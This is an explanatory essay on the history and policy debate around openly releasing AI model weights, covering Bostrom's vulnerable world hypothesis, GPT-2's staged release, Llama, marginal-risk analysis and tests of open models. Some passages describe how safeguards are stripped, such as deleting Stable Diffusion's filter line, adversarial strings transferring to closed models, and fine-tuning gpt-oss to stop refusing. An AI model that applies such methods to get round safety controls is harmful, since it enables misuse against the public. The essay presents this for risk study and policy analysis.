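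Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. At present, states cannot reliably stop small groups from preparing an attack, and the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate. People also have very different motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

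The risk depends on how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb in a year, terrorism would become much worse, but most cities would probably survive. Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years if the same five people could instead make a germ that killed billions after a single release.

Deliberate misuse of widely available AI threatens civilisation only if AI gives people a weapon that is very destructive, fairly easy to use and hard to defend against. Otherwise, wide access may bring more crime as well as benefits, but society can survive the crimes and respond to them. People who disagree about open release may really be disagreeing about whether such a weapon exists.

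If it does exist, a modest restriction on access achieves little. Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million may belong to the apocalyptic residual. At one in a million, 100 million people with access would include about 100 potential attackers. Halving access would leave about 50, which makes no difference if one is enough. Limiting access to 10,000 people would leave about a 1% chance that the group included one. Bostrom similarly estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual by changing people's motives would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because the number of attackers needed could be anything from one to thousands.

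Some of his other cases do not involve wide access. In "safe first strike", a few powerful states can each destroy their rivals without suffering retaliation, so each is tempted to attack first. Keeping the technology from the public would not help. He also considers accidents, such as the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954. American scientists predicted that it would release the energy of 6 million tons of TNT, but it released that of 15 million because they had misunderstood one ingredient.

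Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists checked whether it might ignite the atmosphere and correctly concluded that it would not. Bostrom asks what they would have done if they had instead found a 1% chance of ending all life and needed ten more years to settle the question. They might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would. This is the same racing problem, which can arise with only two competitors.

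### Surveillance as a remedy

Bostrom sees two general remedies for a vulnerable world. The first is policing within each state that is good enough to stop almost anyone from preparing an attack. The second is a world government or other institution able to make states cooperate. He illustrates the first with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI programs analyse the recordings in real time, and human officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that covering everyone in the world at about $140 per person a year would cost less than 1% of world output.

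He recognises that such a system could help a tyrant prevent rebellion. A world government could also fall under the control of a harmful ideology or interest group, and no other country would then be free to show that something else worked better. He offers no view on whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. But he argues that people could not safely wait until a black ball appeared, because the system would take years to build and they might have only days. They could build it in advance and leave it mostly unused, though he admits that this too would make oppression more likely.

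In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson replied that he had not yet seen data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage. He also worried that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that people reason badly about policy when they focus on unlikely extremes, and he stressed the dangers of relying too much on governance. His request for data is reasonable, but past trends are weak evidence about a weapon not yet invented.

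The remedy could also create the danger that worried OpenAI's founders, because whoever controlled the AI programs that watched everyone could use them to stay in power. Bostrom even notes that if the only goal were to prevent devastation, one superpower able to impose its will on the rest would be enough. Someone who fears permanent tyranny almost as much as extinction would need strong evidence of a black ball before accepting such a remedy.

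Narrower measures carry less of this risk. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA for researchers, so nobody else would need their own machine. This approach, which resembles central access to AI, restricts one dangerous tool without watching everyone, but it works only while people know which tool is dangerous and cannot easily build their own.

### AGI that many people could build

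AGI could itself be a black ball. In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Bergal (2020) considered a future in which a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. She thought this more likely if safe AGI was much harder to build than unsafe AGI, if progress depended more on software than on computing power, and if organisations could not keep their software secret. She also thought it more likely if individuals could afford much more computing power and if unsafe AGI could be built by straightforwardly extending existing methods.

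Bergal based this on machine learning at the time, when large organisations made most of the advances but smaller teams soon reproduced them with far fewer resources. She also described a variant in which someone builds safe AGI first, but that AGI cannot protect the world against the unsafe AGIs that follow.

One of her conditions does not currently hold, because few organisations can afford to train a leading model. But the cost of training would offer little protection if a developer published the weights of an AGI or lost control of them.

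### The most optimistic group decides

In Bostrom's nuclear story, one person who disagrees with the ban can end it by publishing the secret. That person might believe that publishing is best for everyone. This is the unilateralist's curse, in which those who most underestimate the harm of an action are the most likely to take it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg had analysed it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

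Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compared this to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner is the person who valued the item most highly and so may well have paid too much. Experienced bidders allow for this by bidding less. Similarly, a laboratory about to publish a dangerous result should ask whether other laboratories have the same result and have decided to withhold it. If they have, their decision is evidence that publishing is a mistake.

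Bostrom and his co-authors first proposed their remedy in a 2013 working paper. Under their "principle of conformity", people in this position should give more weight to what the others think and be less ready to act alone. In the earlier example of ten laboratories with the same dangerous result, requiring six to agree before anyone published would cut the chance of publication from 65% to about one in 7,000, if the laboratories' mistakes were independent. Without a vote, each laboratory would have to reduce its chance of error from 10% to about 1% to bring the chance of publication to 10%.

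A veto creates the opposite problem. If a result is useful but each of ten laboratories has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, letting any one of them block publication means a 65% chance that it goes unpublished. Laboratories may also share an interest in hiding a safety problem, in which case a single company that reveals it benefits everyone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply to Bostrom and his colleagues, defends unilateral action more generally. For publication, the curse matters most when the harm would be large and irreversible, because the other laboratories could not correct the mistake.

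### GPT-2

OpenAI soon had to decide whether and how to release GPT-2, a language model it announced on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI showed that GPT-2 could write coherent passages of a page or more. On familiar subjects it wrote reasonable text about half the time, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

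OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and send spam and phishing messages. It therefore published a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training code and the data. It quoted the Charter's sentence about publishing less and called the decision an experiment, saying it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but expected the delay to limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the implications.

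The February announcement promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May, MIT Technology Review reported, OpenAI changed its approach to a "staged release", in which it published larger versions one at a time and studied the effects of each:

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What else OpenAI released |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | A technical paper and code for generating text |
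| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample texts from all four versions |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A standard legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

The full model came out on 5 November, according to Synced (2019). Before then, OpenAI gave four universities and research centres access to the larger versions under legal agreements or through a secure connection. It was therefore trying two ideas from the 2018 report on malicious use: assessing risks before publication and sharing selectively. Several people, including Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, had worked on both the report and the release.

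### What the monitoring found

To look for misuse of GPT-2, OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns, and consulted experts in security, defence and intelligence (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). They found people talking about misusing the model, but no sign that anyone was writing the necessary code. Most of these people did not understand the technology well, and the talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought it had been prompted by media coverage of OpenAI's February announcement, which had warned of misuse.

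The monitoring could reveal little about skilled attackers, such as intelligence agencies, because they do not plan operations on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. They therefore concluded only that amateurs were a smaller threat than expected.

The partners' experiments showed that some of the predicted harms were at least possible. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of readers in one group considered GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen the best of GPT-2's samples, as a propagandist would. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned the model to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

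GPT-2's text was difficult to detect. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of it. If the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, then on a website where GPT-2 wrote 100 of the 10,000 articles, it would correctly flag 95 articles and wrongly flag 495. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a useful detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

OpenAI released the full model anyway. Readers gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely higher than the 6.72 for the version already available, so it seemed to add little risk. Other organisations had also released larger models since August. This reasoning was an early form of the marginal-risk argument, which compares what a release makes possible with what people can already do.

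The staged release was also a small test of the unilateralist's curse. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and none of them had published a full-size model. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had intended to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show that it was possible. Leahy followed something like the principle of conformity, but a similar model still became public because another group chose to publish.

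### Was OpenAI right to wait?

Many researchers objected in February. The machine-learning expert Jeremy Howard reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) that most academic specialists in language processing had reacted negatively. They thought the model was nothing special and suspected that OpenAI was withholding it to attract publicity. Packt Hub quoted two AI researchers who criticised the decision. Anima Anandkumar told OpenAI that it was doing the "opposite of open", spreading fear and preventing others from reproducing its work. Mark Riedl called the decision a "win-win-win" for OpenAI, saying it had done good work, made the work look more impressive by hiding it, and could talk about saving the world.

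According to Fortune (2025), one AI publication wrote an open letter asking OpenAI to release the model, arguing that the model's importance outweighed the risks. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could progress sustainably only if developers considered how people might misuse what they released.

The critics were right that GPT-2 posed little immediate danger. Nobody found strong evidence of serious misuse during the nine months, and in 2026 Altman called the fear "a misplaced worry". In 2024 Clark, who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, compared the decision to a financial bet in which someone is right about what will happen but wrong about when (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Willison notes that by then anyone could train a model like GPT-2 from scratch for about $20.

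The price shows that OpenAI could have gained little permanent protection by keeping the model secret. Secrecy could only delay others, and the value of the delay depended on what people did with the time. They studied detection, wrote a legal agreement that others could reuse and compared ways of releasing models. Outside researchers went nine months without the full model, though those who thought it unremarkable had less reason to object.

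Altman credits the episode with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing gradually stronger systems so that society can adapt to each. In March 2025, Brundage, who had left OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2 in its account of how its approach to safety had changed. OpenAI moved to structured access for its next large model, GPT-3, and kept the weights private.

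Staged release has continued since the fears about GPT-2 faded. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that some experts still recommend it, but warns that it requires good security. In 2022, Stability AI planned a similar approach for its image generator, Stable Diffusion, offering it as an online service before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked the weights after 12 days.

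The method also lets the developer choose the stages, the partners and the evidence that counts. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. Outside testers could then report bad results without fearing that the developer would exclude them next time.

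## 2020 to 2024: Computing power becomes scarce and trained weights are shared

Students at Brown University copied GPT-2 within months of its announcement. OpenAI's next language model, GPT-3, came out in 2020 and would have been much harder to copy. It had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that training it cost at least $4.6 million.

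OpenAI described the method in a paper but let customers use GPT-3 only through an online service. Brundage's group had suggested this kind of "central access" in 2018.

### Why the method was no longer enough

Bostrom's 2017 model, in which published ideas gave a lone researcher a realistic chance of building AGI, left out the cost of computers. GPT-3 showed how much that omission mattered. Its published design was nearly the same as GPT-2's, and OpenAI had mainly made the model bigger and trained it on more text.

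Researchers at OpenAI had found that a language model's predictions improve smoothly with scaling, which means increasing its parameters, data and compute together. But each further improvement of the same size takes several times as much compute as the last, so a small group that knew the method still could not afford to build a leading model.

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had multiplied by 2.4 each year since 2016, a rate that raises costs more than a thousandfold in eight years. It forecast runs of over $1 billion by 2027. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates, which put the most expensive run up to July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4's in 2023. Costs therefore roughly doubled each year, slightly slower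 than the earlier trend, though the estimates are uncertain and cover only some models.

The final run is also a small part of the expense. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final runs of models it released. The rest went to things like experiments, artificial training data and models that never came out. Total compute spending is higher still. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists Anthropic's entire compute and infrastructure bill as nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

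A company catching up can skip some experiments because it can see what worked for the leaders. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.AI each spent between $140 million and $220 million on research compute over about a year, a small fraction of what OpenAI spent. If they were saving on experiments, a larger share of their spending should have gone to final training runs. Denain and Wu found this at MiniMax (about 23%) but not at Z.AI (12%). With data from only three companies, they could not estimate how much followers save.

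High costs therefore keep most people from building the newest models, but not from matching older ones. By September 2022, about two years after GPT-3 appeared, an equally powerful model would in theory have cost only $450,000 to train. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of about 13 each year since 2023.

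### Using, modifying and building

In 2017, people argued about whether "AI" should be open as if anyone who had it could do everything with it. Once training became expensive, the differences between using a model, modifying it and building its successor mattered a great deal. Open weights let many people use and modify a model, but help them very little with building its successor.

The largest version of Llama 2, a model that Meta released in 2023, shows the difference. The figures for it come from Seger and colleagues:

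| Aim | What people need besides the weights | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use the model | Two high-end chips and some simple code | About $4 an hour to rent the chips |
| Modify it | Training examples, some compute and the knowledge from a graduate course in machine learning | Far less than training a model from scratch |
| Build a model like it | Data, specialist staff and a very large number of chips | $1.7 million to $3.4 million for the final run |
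| Build a leading model in 2026 | The same on a much larger scale, plus years of experiments | Hundreds of millions of dollars for the final run |

Training Llama 2 cost about as much as renting the chips to run one copy continuously for roughly 50 to 100 years. Serving millions of customers takes far more hardware, but an attacker may need only a few answers. Seger and colleagues give the example of someone who needs to find a single flaw in the software that runs a power grid or other vital system.

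Publishing weights therefore affects the risk of deliberate misuse more than the other dangers in dispute. It does less to increase the number of AGI builders, which was Scott Alexander's main fear in 2015, and less to prevent domination by a few than OpenAI's founders had hoped. Everyone may have a copy of the same model, but whoever has the most chips can run the most copies and train the next version. Everyone else gets that version only if its developer publishes it.

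Well-funded rivals are an exception, since they can study a model's weights, train it further or distil it into a model of their own. Meta evidently saw this danger, because Llama 2's licence forbade using the model's output to train other language models.

### From OPT to Llama

Many researchers disliked having to study GPT-3 through a service that its owner controlled. In May 2022 Meta offered them an alternative called OPT. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) complained in *OPT* that few people had the money to reproduce such models, and that the services selling access to them withheld the weights. The largest version of OPT had 175 billion parameters and performed about as well as GPT-3. Meta shared it with interested researchers, along with its code and a logbook of the hardware problems its engineers had met.

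In February 2023 Meta tried the same approach with a better model, LLaMA, and decided case by case which researchers could have the weights. Somebody leaked them within about a week. Model weights usually take up less than 256 gigabytes and fit on a cheap portable drive, so Seger and colleagues expected more leaks. Sharing with selected people had worked for GPT-2, when far fewer people wanted the files.

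In July 2023, Meta let anyone download Llama 2. Businesses could use it freely unless they had more than 700 million monthly users, a limit that affected only a few of Meta's largest competitors. Meta called the model open source, but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of that term, said this was false and misleading because of the restrictions.

Meta released a version of Llama with 405 billion parameters in July 2024, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an open letter explaining why the company shared its models. He compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that overtook its commercial rivals in many uses. He wrote that Meta did not sell access to its models, so giving them away cost it little, and that it did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system. He also thought that keeping models closed would not keep them from China,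 whose spies could steal them.

Zuckerberg also responded to the fear of misuse. He argued that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large companies can hold off attackers because they have more compute. Sam Altman had made a similar argument in 2015, but he imagined many AIs of roughly equal power, whereas Zuckerberg relied on the defenders being stronger. Zuckerberg's version fits a world in which chips are scarce, but it leaves open who would restrain large actors such as Meta. A year later, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

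### When publishing helps defenders

Compute helps defenders only if a defence exists. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) had already examined when publishing research helps defenders more than attackers. It followed the dispute over GPT-2, in which both sides had borrowed ideas from computer security. OpenAI described its staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security term for warning a software maker about a flaw before making it public. The students at Brown replied that such delays usually last about a month, not several. A team at the University of Washington published Grover, a model built to write fake news, so that others could prepare defences against it.

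Shevlane and Dafoe thought that these comparisons made publishing look safer than it was. A publication helps attackers only if they are skilled enough to use it but could not have worked it out themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe called this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a result, of whom 50 could discover it alone and 700 could not use it even with instructions. Publishing it would enable the other 250 to misuse it.

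What a developer publishes affects who gains most from it. A new scientific insight helps experts who had nearly reached it, and code helps people with less skill. Weights matter most to people who cannot afford to train the model. As training becomes more expensive, fewer people can afford it, so publishing weights makes a bigger difference.

Publishing a danger helps defenders if they did not already know about it, if publication leads more people to work on it, and if those people can find a cheap solution that reaches everyone. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. Hackers would probably have found the flaw anyway, and programmers can often release a repair within weeks that removes it completely. Computers then install the new version automatically.

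No one can update human bodies in this way. Scientists have to develop a vaccine and test it on people, manufacturers have to produce it, and health workers have to give it to one person at a time. The first COVID-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally fast, yet regulators authorised them about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Four decades of research have not produced an HIV vaccine. Knowing how to make a weapon also may not help anyone protect against it. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge is no use to someone building a bomb shelter.

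They expected many misuses of AI to be hard to repair because they exploit ordinary social habits. In 2019, for instance, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive by phone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software patch can replace this habit. Software that detects AI output offers limited protection. When Grover's makers filtered its articles through their own detector, the articles that got through were harder to detect, so an attacker with a copy of the detector could pick out the best fakes.

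Shevlane and Dafoe concluded, tentatively, that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They considered only security, not the other benefits of open science. Their contrast between software and biology is still useful because it shows a limit to Zuckerberg's argument. Large companies with more chips may find and repair flaws in computer networks before attackers exploit them, but more chips would not get people vaccinated quickly. There is also less reason for optimism about software than there was in 2020, because AI models can now find and exploit software flaws on their own, while many users are still slow to install repairs.

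### Other ways to get the benefits

Seger and colleagues built on this work in September 2023, two months after Llama 2 came out. They focused on foundation models, large general models that people can adapt to many tasks. They agreed that open release had so far done much more good than harm. But they thought some models would soon be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first, and that it was prudent to assume this of the next generation.

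One reason was that users could easily remove safeguards. They could switch off the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a single line of code. Researchers had also used the weights of open models to find strings of characters that made those models obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on GPT-4 and other closed models, so publishing one developer's weights had weakened the protections of others.

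Fixes to AI models are also less likely to spread than fixes to ordinary software. People have a reason to install a word processor update because it makes the program work better, but a safety update often stops a model from doing something, and anyone who wants it to do that will keep the old version.

Seger and colleagues then took three benefits that people expect from openness and looked for safer ways to get them:

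- **Finding faults.** Developers could give outside testers special access to a model, release it in stages, or reward members of the public who report dangerous behaviour. When OpenAI tried such rewards with ChatGPT, it received over 1,500 entries for $20,000 worth of prizes, but few told it anything new.
- **Speeding up useful research.** Developers could let approved researchers study and fine-tune a model through a special service, or download it after a check on who they were.
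- **Spreading control.** Companies could let representative groups of citizens take part in major decisions, and governments could regulate the companies.

The weakness of the first two is that someone has to choose who gets access. Seger and colleagues acknowledged that a developer might pick friendly testers, or shape what outsiders study by deciding what they may see. They suggested that an independent body handle access requests. Some research also needs everything open weights provide. Researchers who study how models work internally, for example, need to examine and change the weights directly, although in 2023 their methods were not yet good enough for the largest models.

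They argued that open weights spread control less than supporters claim. Of the four kinds of democratisation Elizabeth Seger had distinguished, open release does the most for development and the least for governance. Even in development, the company that releases the model may gain the most, because it can build outside improvements into its own products and hire people who already know its tools. This fits Meta's position well, but it is not an argument for closed models, which leave outsiders with even less influence.

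Later models have developed dangerous abilities, as the paper predicted. Developers have nevertheless published the weights of models far stronger than Llama 2, and no one has used them to cause harm on the scale the paper warned of, such as tens of thousands of deaths. That is good evidence about the risk from the models of 2023 and weaker evidence about the risk from the newest ones. It also suggests that the paper's advice to treat the next generation as potentially too dangerous to release was premature.

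### Marginal risk, step by step

Five months later, 25 researchers from universities, companies and non-profits answered this kind of warning. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that the relevant question was how much risk open models added to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. A model that explains how a virus spreads adds little if the same explanation is on Wikipedia. They called the addition "marginal risk" and proposed six steps for assessing it. They tried the steps on automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to search other software for flaws:

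| Step | What they found in early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, could use a model to find flaws to exploit. |
| Assess the risk without open models | It was already considerable. An attacker needs only one flaw, and attackers have long had free tools for finding them. |
| Assess the existing defences | Defenders can run the same tools first, protect a system in several layers and pay people who report flaws. |
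| Look for evidence of marginal risk | They knew of no case in which attackers had succeeded with an open model. A closed model's owner might not be able to tell an attacker's request from a defender's. |
| Ask how easily people could defend against any new risk | Models can help defenders too, and defenders have better access to their own systems. |
| State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders will keep their access to the best tools and invest in using them, and better models will not greatly change the balance. |

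Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people by following the same steps. Open image models had already caused clear harm, since users could fine-tune them to depict a particular person and run them on a laptop or phone. It was no longer feasible to stop the models from spreading, but websites could still remove the images and any model versions made to produce them.

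Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. One of the six was Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks, which had not shown that open models made such attacks more likely. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet produced enough evidence to show whether open models were safe.

The two groups disagreed more about what to do when facts were missing than about the facts themselves. Suppose that releasing a model openly would bring benefits worth 10 units a year, but has a 2% chance of making possible a permanent harm worth 1,000. Six months of testing would delay 5 units of benefits. If the tests would catch half of all such dangers, they would prevent an average of 10 units of harm, so it would be better to wait. If the chance of harm were 0.5%, they would prevent only 2.5 units, and it would be better to release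 the model at once. The break-even point is 1%, and nobody in 2024 could say whether the next model's risk would be above or below it. The two papers also considered different models, as Kapoor and colleagues assessed existing ones while Seger's group was worried about future ones.

The final row of the table is the most outdated. Tests in 2025 and 2026 show that models have become much better at finding and exploiting flaws, so the 2024 finding of low risk is no longer reliable. The method remains more useful than the finding because stating the assumptions makes it clear which part of the analysis needs redoing.

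The framework also has gaps that matter for catastrophic risk. It covers known kinds of deliberate misuse, and Kapoor and colleagues say it cannot account for unforeseen dangers. They left out scenarios in which an AI escapes human control, calling them speculative. The framework does not compare the risks of a release with its benefits, such as spreading power more widely, so it is not enough on its own for deciding whether to publish a model.

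### The US government decides to watch

President Biden had ordered a study of open weights in October 2023. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, conducted it and received 332 public comments. In July 2024, a week after Zuckerberg's letter, NTIA published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor open models and prepare to act if the risks grew.

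The agency thought restrictions would make it harder for outsiders to study advanced AI and might drive investment to other countries. It also thought they would achieve little if foreign developers kept publishing. It judged that no model at the time, open or closed, gave people more help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons than they could find on the internet, but that future models might, especially if developers trained them on specialised data.

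NTIA adopted the idea of marginal risk but defined it more narrowly. It counted a risk only if open models increased it more than closed models did, if it was greater than the risk from other technology, and if future models would add to the risk from models already public. The last condition makes sense for a government, which cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, but it could let a large risk build up in small steps. If regulators blocked only models that raised the yearly chance of a major attack by more than one percentage point over the models already available, ten releases that each added half a point would all pass, and together they would add five points.

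Shevlane and Dafoe had seen this problem in 2020. Researchers often defend publishing a result by saying that somebody else will soon publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe advised them to ignore that argument and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. NTIA also warned that the existence of one unsafe open model did not make it wise to release another.

A bigger difficulty with the plan to monitor was that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after developers had released the dangerous models, as NTIA acknowledged. It also admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's AI plan that July encouraged developers to publish weights.

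The agency's best answer to the timing problem was to test the leading closed models for early warning, since open models would probably gain similar abilities within months or years. It wanted the government to track this delay. By mid-2026, open models were only about four months behind, so a government that found a dangerous ability in a closed model would have about four months to prepare before anyone could download a model with the same ability.

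## 2025 to 2026: What released models show about misuse

Four months of warning helps only if dangerous abilities spread no faster than other abilities. Since 2025, researchers have measured how long open models take to match closed ones at hacking, how dangerous a determined attacker could make an open model, and what defenders do with the same tools. They have learned much more about hacking than about biological weapons.

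### How long new abilities take to spread

Researchers measure how far an open model lags behind closed ones by finding the date when a closed model first reached the same score on a set of tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, came out on 1 December and was 175 days behind. Among older releases, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130, so there is no clear trend.

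The lag is shortest on the day an open model comes out, then grows daily until a better one appears. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Epoch AI instead gives an average lag since January 2026 of four months, or 8 points on its own index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. It puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. The length of task that closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months, so in 4.4 months it grew by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74. At any moment, the best closed model could therefore do tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model could.

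Public tests may overstate the abilities of open models, because developers can train on the questions or on similar ones. The online post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on nine public tests and eight whose questions are secret. Open models were four to six months behind closed models on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the secret ones.

Hacking ability should be measured separately, since a model can be better or worse at hacking than at other things. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had it attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps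 and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was closer to the best closed models at hacking than in general capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Epoch AI found the reverse for the model's successor, GLM-5.3.

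| Source | What the tests covered | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 2 months when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, 3 months by 3 December |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on secret ones |
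| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

For hacking, the estimates of the lag agree fairly well, at four to seven months. AISI had measured six to ten months through most of 2025, so defenders probably have less warning than they used to. However, these lags start when a company releases its closed model. Companies have their strongest models for some time before release, so they could warn defenders earlier than the table implies.

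### How dangerous could someone make gpt-oss?

OpenAI addressed misuse directly in 2025, when it prepared to release gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards, but developers of open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead tried to find out the worst an attacker could do with gpt-oss. They trained private copies to stop refusing harmful requests and to become as capable as possible at either biology or hacking. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

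They compared the results with three Chinese open models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI rates a model's biological ability "High" if it could give beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 below that level.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The version altered for hacking did worse than o3, which was also below the High level for hacking.

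OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisers reviewed the tests and agreed that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field. Another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests, which is the basis of the marginal-risk argument for release. OpenAI released the weights in August 2025.

The study was more demanding than a count of refusals, but it has limits, which don't all bias the result in the same direction. Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open models the same extra training, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added. Most of their biology tests were written questions, which are weak evidence of whether a beginner could succeed in a laboratory. OpenAI was also judging its own product. Finally, the researchers assumed an attacker with 2025 training methods, but people can keep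 improving a published model with later methods.

The study also used o3 as a yardstick, although OpenAI was by then already treating a newer closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High capability in biology. Gpt-oss was therefore released just below a level that closed models had begun to reach. If open models trail closed ones by a few months, comparing each new open model with those already released will eventually justify releasing one above that level, once any other developer has done so.

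### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer could try to keep a model from learning dangerous material in the first place. If this worked, removing the model's safeguards would not give users access to that material.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) on the subject. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods, which developers apply after the main training. Filtering did not reduce any of the unrelated abilities the researchers measured.

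Filtering removes a model's expertise in the filtered material, but the models could still use dangerous information if somebody gave it to them, for example through a search tool. The models were also small by the standards of 2025, and a much larger one might use the ordinary biology it had learned to work out some of what was removed.

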